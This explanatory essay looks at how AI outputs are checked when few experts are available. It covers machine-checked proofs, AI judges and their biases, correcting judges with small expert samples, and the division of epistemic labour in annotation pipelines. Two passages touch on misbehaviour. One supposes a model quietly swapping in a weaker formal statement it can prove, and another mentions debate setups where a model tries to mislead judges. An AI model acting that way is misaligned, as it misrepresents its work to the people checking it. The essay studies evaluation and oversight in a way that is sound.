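Small errors also add up. If a solution has 20 steps and a checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, only about 36% (0.95²⁰) of fully correct solutions would get through without an objection. Splitting a solution into steps works best when checking each step is almost error-free, as it is when a computer checks a formal proof.

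### What a machine-checked proof settles

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it. Authors can mark a step as unproved with the word "sorry", so a reader should also check that no unproved steps remain. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results from its Astra model, and Quartz (2026) reported that the formal proofs contained no such gaps.

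Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never gives a negative result, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A formula copied from a paper without allowing for this may mean something different from the original. A theorem may also assume two properties that no object can have together, which makes it true and easy to prove but means it applies to nothing. Only someone who knows the subject is likely to notice that a definition is slightly too narrow or that an added assumption removes the hard part of the problem.

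The risk is greater when a model translates its own work. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model itself wrote the formal versions of the August results. A model under pressure to produce an accepted proof could substitute a weaker statement that it can prove. Still, a formal proof saves experts a lot of time because they can check the statement and its definitions instead of the whole argument.

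An expert must also confirm that a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems on a website about the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that Bloom had missed.

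### Hundreds of proofs and few readers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but has not endorsed the findings.

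According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a formal version. If each family has one main result, about 216 results have no formal version and are still claims awaiting review. OpenAI had already acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covered an earlier set of research problems, that correctness is hard to establish without experts.

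Errors appeared within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error in one also undermined the other two, and revised 14 more. These 17 are 2.4% of the manuscripts, but that isn't an estimate of the error rate. OpenAI says it found the problems in its own audit, and Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half of the results were published without full verification.

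Qualified readers are even scarcer than mathematicians, since each result needs someone from its own branch of the subject. Even those people may struggle. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The same writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". Such a critique might help a human judge in principle, but it's little use here because the critic may be less capable than the model it criticises, and a reader who can't follow the proof can't tell which is right.

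### When the original researchers do the grading

Most research has no formal proof to check, so deciding whether an experiment was well chosen, or whether its result supports a broad conclusion, takes professional judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, whose findings the agents couldn't look up. The graders were the researchers who wrote those papers and had spent months on the same questions. They graded the agents' attempts as they would a conference submission.

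The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing credits. They did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent tried several ways to detect a particular problem from a model's internal signals, failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". A repeat of one of the questions using GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults.

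The agents also received reviews from AI tools, which give some idea of the help a non-expert could expect. One tool recommended accepting early drafts. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but it mostly returned a "weak reject", which was milder than the experts' verdicts. The final AI reviews raised many of the experts' objections but mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints. A non-expert could have learned from them what was wrong with the papers, but not how much each fault mattered. Both papers were poor, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would recognise a good one.

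The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team publicly doubt that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. But ordinary peer review is a weak alternative. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The original authors are better qualified than ordinary reviewers, but each review takes days and very few people can write one, which is why the sample is so small.

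### From known answers to unknown ones

The accuracy figures for assisted judges all come from questions whose answers the researchers already had. There is a reasonable argument for relying on these figures when nobody can verify the answer, since the judges didn't know the answers and so were in much the same position. A technique that leads judges to the truth in many subjects, even when a model is trying to mislead them, can't depend on one subject or on the model's honesty. Bowman and colleagues add that a technique should work on the first attempt, without feedback from experts, and continue to work as models improve.

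Michael and colleagues' results offer slight support for the last condition. When skilled people replaced GPT-4, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. If the pattern is real, debate should become more useful as models get better at arguing, but the study was too small to establish either change.

A serious objection is that questions with known answers are a biased sample, because somebody was able to settle them. If judges got 300 such questions right in a row, their error rate on similar questions would probably be below 1%, but that estimate wouldn't cover questions that no expert can settle. In the story debates, an honest debater could usually win by quoting a passage. A mistake in a long new proof may have no short demonstration, and if the honest debater can't find the mistake, the judge never hears about it. A model more capable than every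 expert could also make mistakes that the experts who grade a sandwiching experiment would miss.

The objection seems right about the most capable systems, but researchers can narrow the gap by testing judges on questions whose answers will become known later. OpenAI plans to add formal proofs for more of its manuscripts, and specialists will determine whether others are correct. Mathematicians from other fields could judge the unformalised results now, with the help of critiques or debates, and compare their verdicts with the outcome in a few years. This test would cover only the results that someone eventually checked.

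## Can an AI judge replace expert raters, and how many expert labels does it still need?

A specialist may take days to review one AI-written paper, and a non-expert aided by a critique or debate still needs time for every item. An AI judge can grade thousands of answers in that time at little cost. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers already use such judges to compare models, supply rewards during training and filter training data. A judge's systematic errors can therefore affect both test scores and trained models.

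### How an AI judge grades

The judge receives instructions, a question and one or two answers, and produces a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes two basic forms. In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same question or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Single scores can miss small differences between answers and may shift when a developer replaces the judge model. Pairwise comparisons are more stable, but their number grows quickly, since 5 models form 10 pairs and 50 models form 1,225.

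AI judges also have biases unrelated to correctness. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites earlier findings that judges tend to favour their own outputs, longer answers and answers with lists, and that the order of the options can change the verdict. A common precaution is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and count a changed verdict as a tie.

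An expert can make the judge's task easier by writing a reference answer or a rubric. If the reference for the diclofenac question mentions the risk of bleeding, the judge only has to detect that the chatbot's reply omits it. Without a reference, the judge has to supply the pharmacology itself. *Agent-as-a-Judge* focuses on newer judges that run explicit checks before giving a verdict. Such a judge could look up the two drugs in an interaction database, although the databases differ on this pair.

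### Judges with and without an expert's answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reference answer helps an AI judge. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One question is about the first-year expense of a two-year telephone lease that costs $21,000 in total and starts on 1 April. Nine of the 24 months fall in that year, so the answer is $7,875. A judge that overlooked the start date would calculate $10,500 and mark the correct answer wrong.

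The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older chatbot test. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 answers. AI judges then graded the answers with no reference answer, with one they had generated themselves, or with one a person had written.

When GPT-4o picked the correct answer from a pair using a reference it had written itself, its agreement with the human graders (kappa) was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it couldn't. Human-written references restored much of the lost agreement, and with them a much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, could judge better than GPT-4o did without them. The human graders had marked GPT-4o correct on only 68.1% of the finance questions, so its judgements were unreliable on about a third of them.

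A wrong reference answer can make an AI judge less accurate than no reference at all. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement with the human graders was 0.69 with a human-written reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Wrong references also occur by accident. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 had written, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

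The judges in this study are now old. Newer models can answer more of the questions, though they presumably still judge poorly on the harder ones they can't answer. The researchers also left out the 14% of answers on which the human graders reached no clear verdict, so the figures describe the easier cases. The main practical lesson is that an hour spent writing a reference answer is more useful than an hour spent grading, because the reference can be reused for every model tested later.

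### Labelling from a guideline alone

Many annotation projects have no reference answers because their purpose is to produce the labels. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six models on such work in finance, law and biomedicine. They took 200 items from each of five expert-labelled datasets and gave the models the same written guidelines.

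The best of the four standard models matched the experts' labels on 86.5% of items in one legal dataset but only 47.0% in the other. A developer who had tested the judge only on the first dataset would have overestimated its ability in law. Telling the four models to reason step by step lowered each one's average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points. Two models built for longer reasoning were rarely significantly better.

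The researchers also had groups of three models discuss their labels. Discussion improved accuracy and made agreement nearly perfect, but the groups often settled on a wrong label when one member had started with the right one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, whether or not it was correct.

All six models are at least a year old. The study also didn't measure how often a new human expert given only the guideline would match the stored labels, so a vague guideline may explain part of the 47% result.

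### Rubrics and direct comparisons

A rubric lets an expert specify in advance what a judge should look for. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test based on health conversations, physicians wrote criteria and a model checks each reply against them. A pharmacist's criteria for the diclofenac question might require that the reply warn of bleeding and tell the man to consult a pharmacist first. A model can check both without much pharmacology. But if the reply also includes a made-up safe dose and no criterion covers doses, its score doesn't drop.

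*FrontierFinance* (2026) compared an AI judge with human experts on long professional finance tasks. A detailed rubric raised the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' from 0.20 to 0.62. Even with the rubric, the judge consistently scored AI outputs higher than the experts did, which would distort any comparison with human work. Such a bias can also distort the ranking of AI systems if it favours some systems over others. The researchers excluded Claude Sonnet 4.6 from one analysis because the judge built on it favoured that model's outputs.

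OpenAI's GDPval test uses direct comparison instead of a rubric, because experts also judge professional work on structure, style and relevance. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work. Each needed at least four years of experience, and the average was 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz.

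For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared AI and human work without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took over an hour. The researchers collected three outputs per task from each model and had three experts grade each output, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. One person making each comparison separately would need about a year of full-time work.

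To reduce this cost, OpenAI trained an AI grader to imitate the experts' choices. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If chance agreement is about 50%, the experts beat it by 21 points and the grader by only 16. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts, and it could not grade every task.

*EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions, shows why developers want a substitute for expert raters. Human experts grade its answers, and its organisers expect it to become infeasible to add new models as they lose access to those experts. A new panel would give different scores, so a fair comparison would require it to regrade the old models. The organisers still favour human evaluation, although they tested only one AI judge.

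### When a judge seems to agree better than the experts

An AI judge can agree with the experts' average more closely than the experts agree with each other. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) reports this result for ratings of GPT-5.6's replies to people who had described their distress on Reddit. Two clinically trained raters and two AI judges scored how much each reply comforted the person, offered another perspective, or endorsed the person's account of events. The clinically trained raters both scored 60 replies.

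The table adds an estimate of how well a third, equally reliable clinician would agree with the average of the first two. The estimate is r / √((1 + r)/2), where r is kappa treated as an ordinary correlation.

| Behaviour | Clinicians with each other | Third clinician with their average (estimate) | Qwen 3.8 Max with their average | Claude Sonnet 5 with their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
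| Offering another perspective | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Endorsing the person's account | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

As with the psychiatrists' ratings, averaging reduces the effect of each clinician's habits and mistakes, so any rater who follows the clinicians' shared judgment will agree more with the average than with either clinician's own score. For this reason, Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the judges outperformed the clinicians.

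Both judges fell short of the estimate for a third clinician on comforting and offering another perspective but exceeded it on endorsement, so averaging explains only part of their apparent lead. But with so few replies, the clinicians' true kappa on endorsement could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. If it were 0.64, a third clinician would reach 0.71, more than either judge.

Even a real lead would show only that the judges match what the two clinicians have in common. If one clinician notices a subtle endorsement that the other misses, the average gives that insight half weight, so a judge that also misses it scores only slightly lower. With three or more experts, a fairer test is to leave one out and compare both that expert and the judge with the average of the others.

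The study gives a stronger reason to replace non-experts. About three untrained people also rated each reply, and their average rating on endorsement agreed with the clinicians' at a kappa of only 0.41. Their majority vote missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsing behaviour that both clinicians found.

### Correcting the judge with a small expert sample

A team can use an AI judge with known faults if it measures them. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, combines many judge labels with a small random sample that experts have also labelled:

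estimate = judge's average over all items + average of (expert label − judge label) on the expert sample

Suppose a judge passes 82% of 10,000 chatbot replies. Experts then check another 200 replies, drawn at random from the same source, which the judge has also graded:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 138 | 22 | 160 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 142 | 58 | 200 |

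The judge passes 18 more replies than the experts do, which is 9% of the sample, so the corrected pass rate is 82% − 9% = 73%.

The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample, has two sources. The judge's average over 10,000 replies is very stable, with a standard error of about 0.4 points. The correction rests on only 200 replies. The difference between the two labels is −1 for the 22 false passes, +1 for the four false fails and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 26/200 − 0.09², or about 0.122. The standard error of the estimate is therefore:

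√(0.122/200 + 0.82 × 0.18/10,000) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

The 200 expert labels alone would give a pass rate of 71% with a standard error of 3.2 points. Without a judge, the team would need about 330 expert labels to reduce that error to 2.5 points, so the judge has replaced about 130. The uncorrected figure of 82% looks far more precise than either estimate, but it is biased, and collecting more judge labels would reduce only its random error.

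Mixing the corrected estimate with the experts' own average can make it more precise. In this example, the best mixture gives the corrected estimate about 75% of the weight. The combined estimate is 72.5% with a standard error of 2.4 points, as precise as an average of about 360 expert labels.

The calculation works only if the replies that experts label are chosen at random. If the team sends them only replies that look suspicious, their corrections will exaggerate the judge's errors on the rest. The method also treats the expert labels as true, so if the experts shared a false belief, it would correct towards that belief. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored only 15 of 54 code-quality items, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. By the paper's own account, its agreement figures therefore mostly compare a judge with another model.

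*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into its estimate of how many replies are good. In one example, the judge passes 97% of good replies and 38% of bad ones. A pass rate of 82% would then mean that (0.82 − 0.38) / (0.97 − 0.38), or about 75%, of the replies are good. The judge's error rates may change with the subject or the model, so a team shouldn't reuse them without checking.

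### How many expert labels a judge can save

A judge must be substantially better than the model it grades to save most of the expert labels. Dorner and colleagues consider pass-or-fail grading by a judge that agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right. They prove that such a judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed, however many judge labels the team collects. The limit applies to any method that is correct on average and uses random samples without modelling how the labels depend on each question.

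Consider a model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge that is also right about 90 of the 100 answers. The judge makes ten mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers to find. How much it helps depends on which mistakes they are:

| The judge's ten mistakes | Greatest possible saving |
|---|---|
| It catches all ten wrong answers but also fails ten right ones | As good as 1.8 times the expert labels |
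| It misses five wrong answers and fails five right ones | As good as 1.25 times the expert labels |
| It passes everything | None |

At best, half of the failures the judge reports are real, and experts still have to find out how many are. In general, the judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts'. Under the theorem's conditions, ρ² can't exceed one half, so this factor can't exceed two.

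If the judge makes only a fraction ε of the model's mistakes, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could in principle replace three-quarters of the expert labels. Most judges fall well below this limit. The judge in the worked example makes 13 mistakes per 100 replies and the model makes 29, which puts the limit at about 4.5, but the judge's correlation with the experts allows a factor of only 1.8.

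The next table applies the formula to the model in that example, which passes 71% of the time according to the experts. It assumes unlimited judge labels.

| Standard error wanted | Expert labels alone | With the judge in the example | With a judge that halves the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 229 | 125 | 114 |
| 2 points | 515 | 282 | 257 |
| 1 point | 2,059 | 1,129 | 1,030 |

Dorner and colleagues tested their result on the MMLU exam questions and on MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor somewhat, but not above two when the model was better than the judge. The models date from 2024, but the theorem doesn't depend on them, and it also applies to crowd workers whose majority vote is less accurate than the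 model they grade.

The limit matters most when developers test a new model that may be better than any available judge. Without a correction, a weaker judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model X gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model Y gets them right plus 10 more. The judge would give X a score of 95 and Y a score of 90, because it counts every extra right answer as a mistake.

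Expert labels for one model don't fully correct the judge's scores for the next, because the judge's bias can differ between models. *From Calculation to Adjudication*, a study of mathematics problems, found that judges tend to favour stronger models even when those models' answers are wrong. A developer therefore needs new expert labels for each important release, which is difficult when the original experts are no longer available.

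The theorem allows larger savings when judging is much easier than doing the task. For example, a judge can be nearly perfect at checking replies against a pharmacist's reference answer, even if the chatbot often gets the answer wrong. The pharmacist's work then goes into writing the reference answer instead of labeling replies.

### An AI auditor in mathematics, physics and chemistry

The difficulty of judging varies sharply between subjects, even for recent models. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used an AI auditor to find solutions that reach the right answer by an invalid shortcut. For example, a model had to identify a thallium salt from its metal content of 81%. The model recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that it matched, but never ruled out the carbonate or the nitrate.

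The researchers chose 300 solutions by leading models to hard problems, deliberately including many that the auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had flagged. Twenty-one experts with doctorates then labelled them without seeing its verdicts, one expert per solution. The reported percentages imply these counts:

| Subject | Flagged by the auditor | Shortcuts confirmed among these | Passed by the auditor | Shortcuts found among these | Kappa |
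|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 51 | 39 | 50 | 7 | 0.62 |
| Physics | 28 | 15 | 72 | 12 | 0.37 |
| Chemistry | 28 | 13 | 71 | 21 | 0.16 |

In chemistry, the auditor agreed with the experts on 63 of 99 solutions. It would have agreed on 65 if it had passed every solution. The confidence interval for kappa runs from −0.04 to 0.36, so the result is compatible with no agreement beyond chance.

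Ren and colleagues say the auditor missed the shortcuts mainly because it had limited ability to redo the scientific work. Detecting the thallium shortcut requires calculating the metal content of the rival salts. In a mathematics solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The auditor accepted the claim, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867.

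Some of the disagreement may come from the experts. Each solution has only one label, so the study can't show how often two chemists would agree, and the experts marked some cases as borderline. Still, the gap between mathematics and chemistry is large enough that a developer shouldn't assume a judge tested in one field will work in another.

The researchers then refined the instructions and had Gemini, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 vote, excluding each model from judging its own solutions. Agreement with the experts rose only to 75.4% overall and 64.9% in chemistry. The panel wrongly flagged 32 of 190 sound solutions and missed 40 of 103 shortcuts. Compared with the single auditor, which had missed 40 of 107 shortcuts, the panel raised slightly fewer false alarms but missed just as many shortcuts.

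The expert labels were still useful for correcting the totals. The auditor flagged about 21% of all chemistry solutions from the three strongest models. After accounting for false flags and missed shortcuts, the researchers estimated that about 38% contained a shortcut.

### Which answers should experts see?

Many teams would like the judge to handle routine answers and send doubtful ones to an expert, for example when the judge reports low confidence or several judges disagree. Like a crowd's unanimous mistakes, however, the judge's confident errors never reach the expert.

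Using several AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Ren and colleagues found a kappa of 0.81 between Gemini and Claude on a sample of 300 solutions, but each model had a kappa of only about 0.5 with the human experts on the solutions used to refine the instructions. The two models evidently share many errors, which would go uncaught if experts reviewed only the solutions on which the models disagree.

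Sending experts the items on which AI judges disagree works less well if the judges discuss the items first. In the experiments by Tseng and colleagues, fewer than ten items remained in dispute after two rounds of discussion, so almost none would have gone to an expert. A team should therefore select items using the judges' independent verdicts.

Doubtful answers that a judge sends to experts can also distort a model's score if the experts never label them. Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge can introduce a new bias if it abstains more often on answers the model gets wrong. If the team drops those answers, the model looks better than it is.

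Suppose an AI judge grades 10,000 replies and marks 1,000 as doubtful, which experts then label. The other 9,000 verdicts are confident, but 300 of them pass replies that fail to mention a dangerous drug interaction. If the experts also checked 200 confident verdicts at random, they would find six or seven of these errors on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.1%. The team would need 1,200 expert labels instead of 10,000. It could use the experts' labels for the doubtful replies and use the random sample to correct the judge's average for the rest.

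The random check also has to continue after the first test, because the model and the questions people ask will change. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends that financial firms calibrate judges for high-risk uses against human-rated examples and have subject experts recheck the judges periodically.

Rare errors are still hard to find with random checks. If only 30 of the 9,000 confident verdicts were wrong, a random check of 200 would miss all 30 about half the time. If those 30 were among 300 replies about drug combinations, checking 50 of those replies would reveal about five. But the team would know to check that group only if someone already suspected that the judge was weak on drug combinations.

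## Who knows what in an annotation pipeline, and what is lost between them?

Someone in the pipeline may well suspect that the judge is weak on drug combinations. A rater who has hesitated over a dozen replies about blood thinners knows that she can't judge them, and a pharmacist who read the guideline would notice that it doesn't mention interactions. This knowledge helps only if it reaches the people who decide what to check. An annotation pipeline splits one judgement among people who may never meet, and philosophers have long studied similar divisions of labour in language and science.

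### Who decides what a word covers

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that people use many words for things they can't identify. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms. The word refers to elms because some speakers can identify them and the others defer to those speakers. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour.

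A guideline author relies on the same division when telling raters to fail any reply that omits a "major interaction". Neither the author nor the rater needs to know which drug pairs qualify, as long as both mean what a competent pharmacist would mean and somebody consults a pharmacist in doubtful cases. If nobody does, each rater uses their own idea of "major", and the labels no longer record the judgement the author wanted. The author could avoid this by defining "major" as Lexicomp's "major" grade. Raters would then apply the word consistently, but they would be reporting a database entry, and the databases disagree about the interaction between apixaban and diclofenac.

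Annotators can also end up deferring to the customer instead of to the people who know the subject. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), studied companies that label images for AI developers and found that clients' categories reach annotators as instructions from above. A client is entitled to decide what it wants to measure, but that doesn't make it competent to say which drug pairs are dangerous. A finished label doesn't show whether its category came from a pharmacist or a project manager.

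### Believing a label without the evidence

Most people who rely on a label could not check it themselves. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that a layperson can rationally believe something on an expert's word if they have good reasons to think the expert has good reasons for it. This holds even if the layperson has not done the necessary inquiry, could not do it, and would not understand the expert's reasons. People who insisted on working everything out for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, because nobody has the time or talent to investigate everything.

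On this view, a laboratory can reasonably trust a label that none of its staff could have produced. But Hardwig adds that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. The laboratory may trust a vendor, which trusts a reviewer, who trusts a rater. If the rater judged only the tone of the reply about diclofenac, nobody in the chain has grounds for calling the reply medically correct, even if each person's trust was reasonable.

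A long chain of trust is fragile even when every link is fairly reliable. Suppose a user trusts the laboratory, which trusts the vendor, which trusts the reviewer, who trusts the rater, who trusts the guideline. If each of the five links is sound 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain is sound only 59% of the time. Each link would have to be sound about 98% of the time for the chain to reach 90%.

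Hardwig also claims that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for what the expert believes. This seems too strong, since a reliable pharmacist's verdict does make it more probable that a drug interaction exists. Hardwig defends the claim with a case in which two experts disagree. The layperson's reasons for trusting one expert can't answer the other's evidence, and only the trusted expert's own evidence can. This case applies to annotation even if the claim is too strong. If an outside pharmacist objects to a "correct" label, the laboratory can't settle the matter by citing the rater's degree. It needs the rater's reasons, which are lost if the pipeline stored only the label.

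This problem is smaller in science, even in very large teams. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team arrived at a given number. He concludes that either a person can know something without the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the whole group. But the physicists who drafted the paper sent it to their co-authors for correction, and the team met to argue about how to analyse the data. Raters who never see the finished dataset can't correct it in this way.

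Of everyone in the pipeline, the user has the least information for deciding whether to trust the advice. According to Hardwig, a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. The man who takes apixaban can't check for any of these problems, because he doesn't know who judged the chatbot's advice or whether anyone did.

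### How a vendor can choose an expert

Somebody has to decide which experts to trust in the first place. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two rival experts without being able to assess the subject. A vendor with no pharmacist on its staff faces this problem when two applicants label the same reply differently. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. A reputation for expertise is a separate matter, and Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help a novice see past it:

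| Evidence | How a vendor might use it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Compare the reasons the two applicants give | The vendor can't check the technical premises |
| Agreement from other experts | See whether other raters chose the same label | They may all rely on one source |
| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | Check degrees and professional licences | They cover a field, not a particular question |
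| Interests and biases | Ask who pays the applicant and for what | Some interests are hidden |
| Track record | Compare past labels with answers that later became known | Many answers never become known |

Experts' arguments can help a novice judge who knows more, even if the novice doesn't fully follow them. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never replies, Goldman considers this a sign that the first knows more. Quick and fluent answers are a much weaker sign, since a good debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing more. This is another reason to doubt interviews that reward fluent speech.

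Agreement among raters can mislead for the same reasons that majority votes can. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so counting them adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Raters who all learned about drug interactions from one training document come close to this. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind the example is not true in general. This is partly right, because followers who choose their leader carefully add some information by their choice. A vendor can find out how much the raters' agreement adds by asking them which sources they used.

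*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic and proposes giving up the search for a solution. Vendors are in a better position than Goldman's novice, however, because they can pay a third expert to write test questions or examine the applicants' reasons. But they still have to choose the third expert, and Hardwig observes that using experts to rank other experts only extends a person's dependence on them.

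### Why reviewers should not all look for the same fault

Once a team has several reviewers, it must decide what each should look for. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, analysed a similar choice in science. Suppose two rival theories about the structure of a molecule have a 70% and a 30% chance of success. Each scientist has good reason to work on the more likely one. But if they all do, there is a 30% chance that nobody finds the structure, so the community does better if some work on the other theory.

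The same reasoning applies to review. Suppose that a reply has one serious fault, with a 70% chance that it is a missed interaction and a 30% chance that it is a wrong dose. Each reviewer looks for one kind of fault and finds it 60% of the time if it is there. Three reviewers can then divide the work in several ways:

| Reviewers looking for interactions | Reviewers checking doses | Chance of finding the fault |
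|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 66% |
| 2 | 1 | 77% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% |

A third reviewer adds less than 7 percentage points if they look for interactions again, but 18 points if they check doses instead. Giving every reviewer the same instructions therefore wastes expert time, even though those instructions are the most sensible ones for a reviewer working alone.

Kitcher also argues that ambition can help spread scientists across different lines of research, because a scientist who joins a less crowded one has a better chance of getting the credit. Raters often have the opposite incentive, since a rater whose job depends on agreeing with the others has a reason to look where they look and to keep quiet about an unusual fault. The argument assumes that everyone would recognise a fault once someone found it. When experts hold conflicting professional standards, reviewers with different approaches may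 disagree about what counts as a fault.

### The Gemini raters and the skip rule

A dispute at Google shows that one instruction can determine whether raters are able to signal that a task is beyond their expertise. GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by the Japanese company Hitachi, supplies contractors who evaluate answers from Google's chatbot Gemini. Until December 2024, its guidelines told them to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise for it, for example in coding or mathematics. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background who could skip a niche question about cardiology.

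That month, the news site TechCrunch reported on internal guidance that reversed the rule. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, the new version read "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters had to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could skip a task only if much of the information was missing or if the task contained harmful content that required special consent forms. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to improve accuracy by passing the task to someone better.

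Google replied that raters also give feedback on style, format and other things besides content. It said their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, since raters were judging only what they understood. The company also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a new benchmark that checks a model's answers for accuracy against the material it receives.

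Google's defence has some merit. Anyone who reads English can judge whether an answer about cardiology is well organised, and letting every rater skip hard questions may leave those questions unrated. The old rule also relied on raters to recognise when they didn't know enough, and a rater with a false belief about apixaban would not recognise it.

But ratings can matter a lot without directly changing an algorithm. If a company uses them to choose between two versions of a chatbot, inflated scores for confident medical answers could lead it to release the worse one. Google's statement was also about ratings, but GlobalLogic's workers did more than rate. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes one worker who often rewrote AI responses or wrote detailed instructions used to train Google's products.

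The effect of the new rule depends heavily on what happens to the notes. Suppose five raters score the reply about diclofenac from 1 to 5. Four know no pharmacology, so they judge its clarity, give it a 5 and add the required note. The fifth is a pharmacist and gives it a 1 because it omits the bleeding risk. The average is 4.2, which looks excellent. If the team reads the notes and separates the two kinds of judgement, it sees a 5 for clarity and a 1 for safety, and knows that only one rater was qualified to judge safety. Google did not explain in its reply to Engadget how it uses the notes.

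Letting raters skip questions they can't judge may not have cost much. If only one rater in 20 can judge a question and the system offers it to raters at random, an average of 19 people will skip it before it reaches someone suitable. At half a minute each, that takes less than ten minutes of paid time. A record of the skips would also show which subjects the workforce can't cover, and so which experts the company should hire next.

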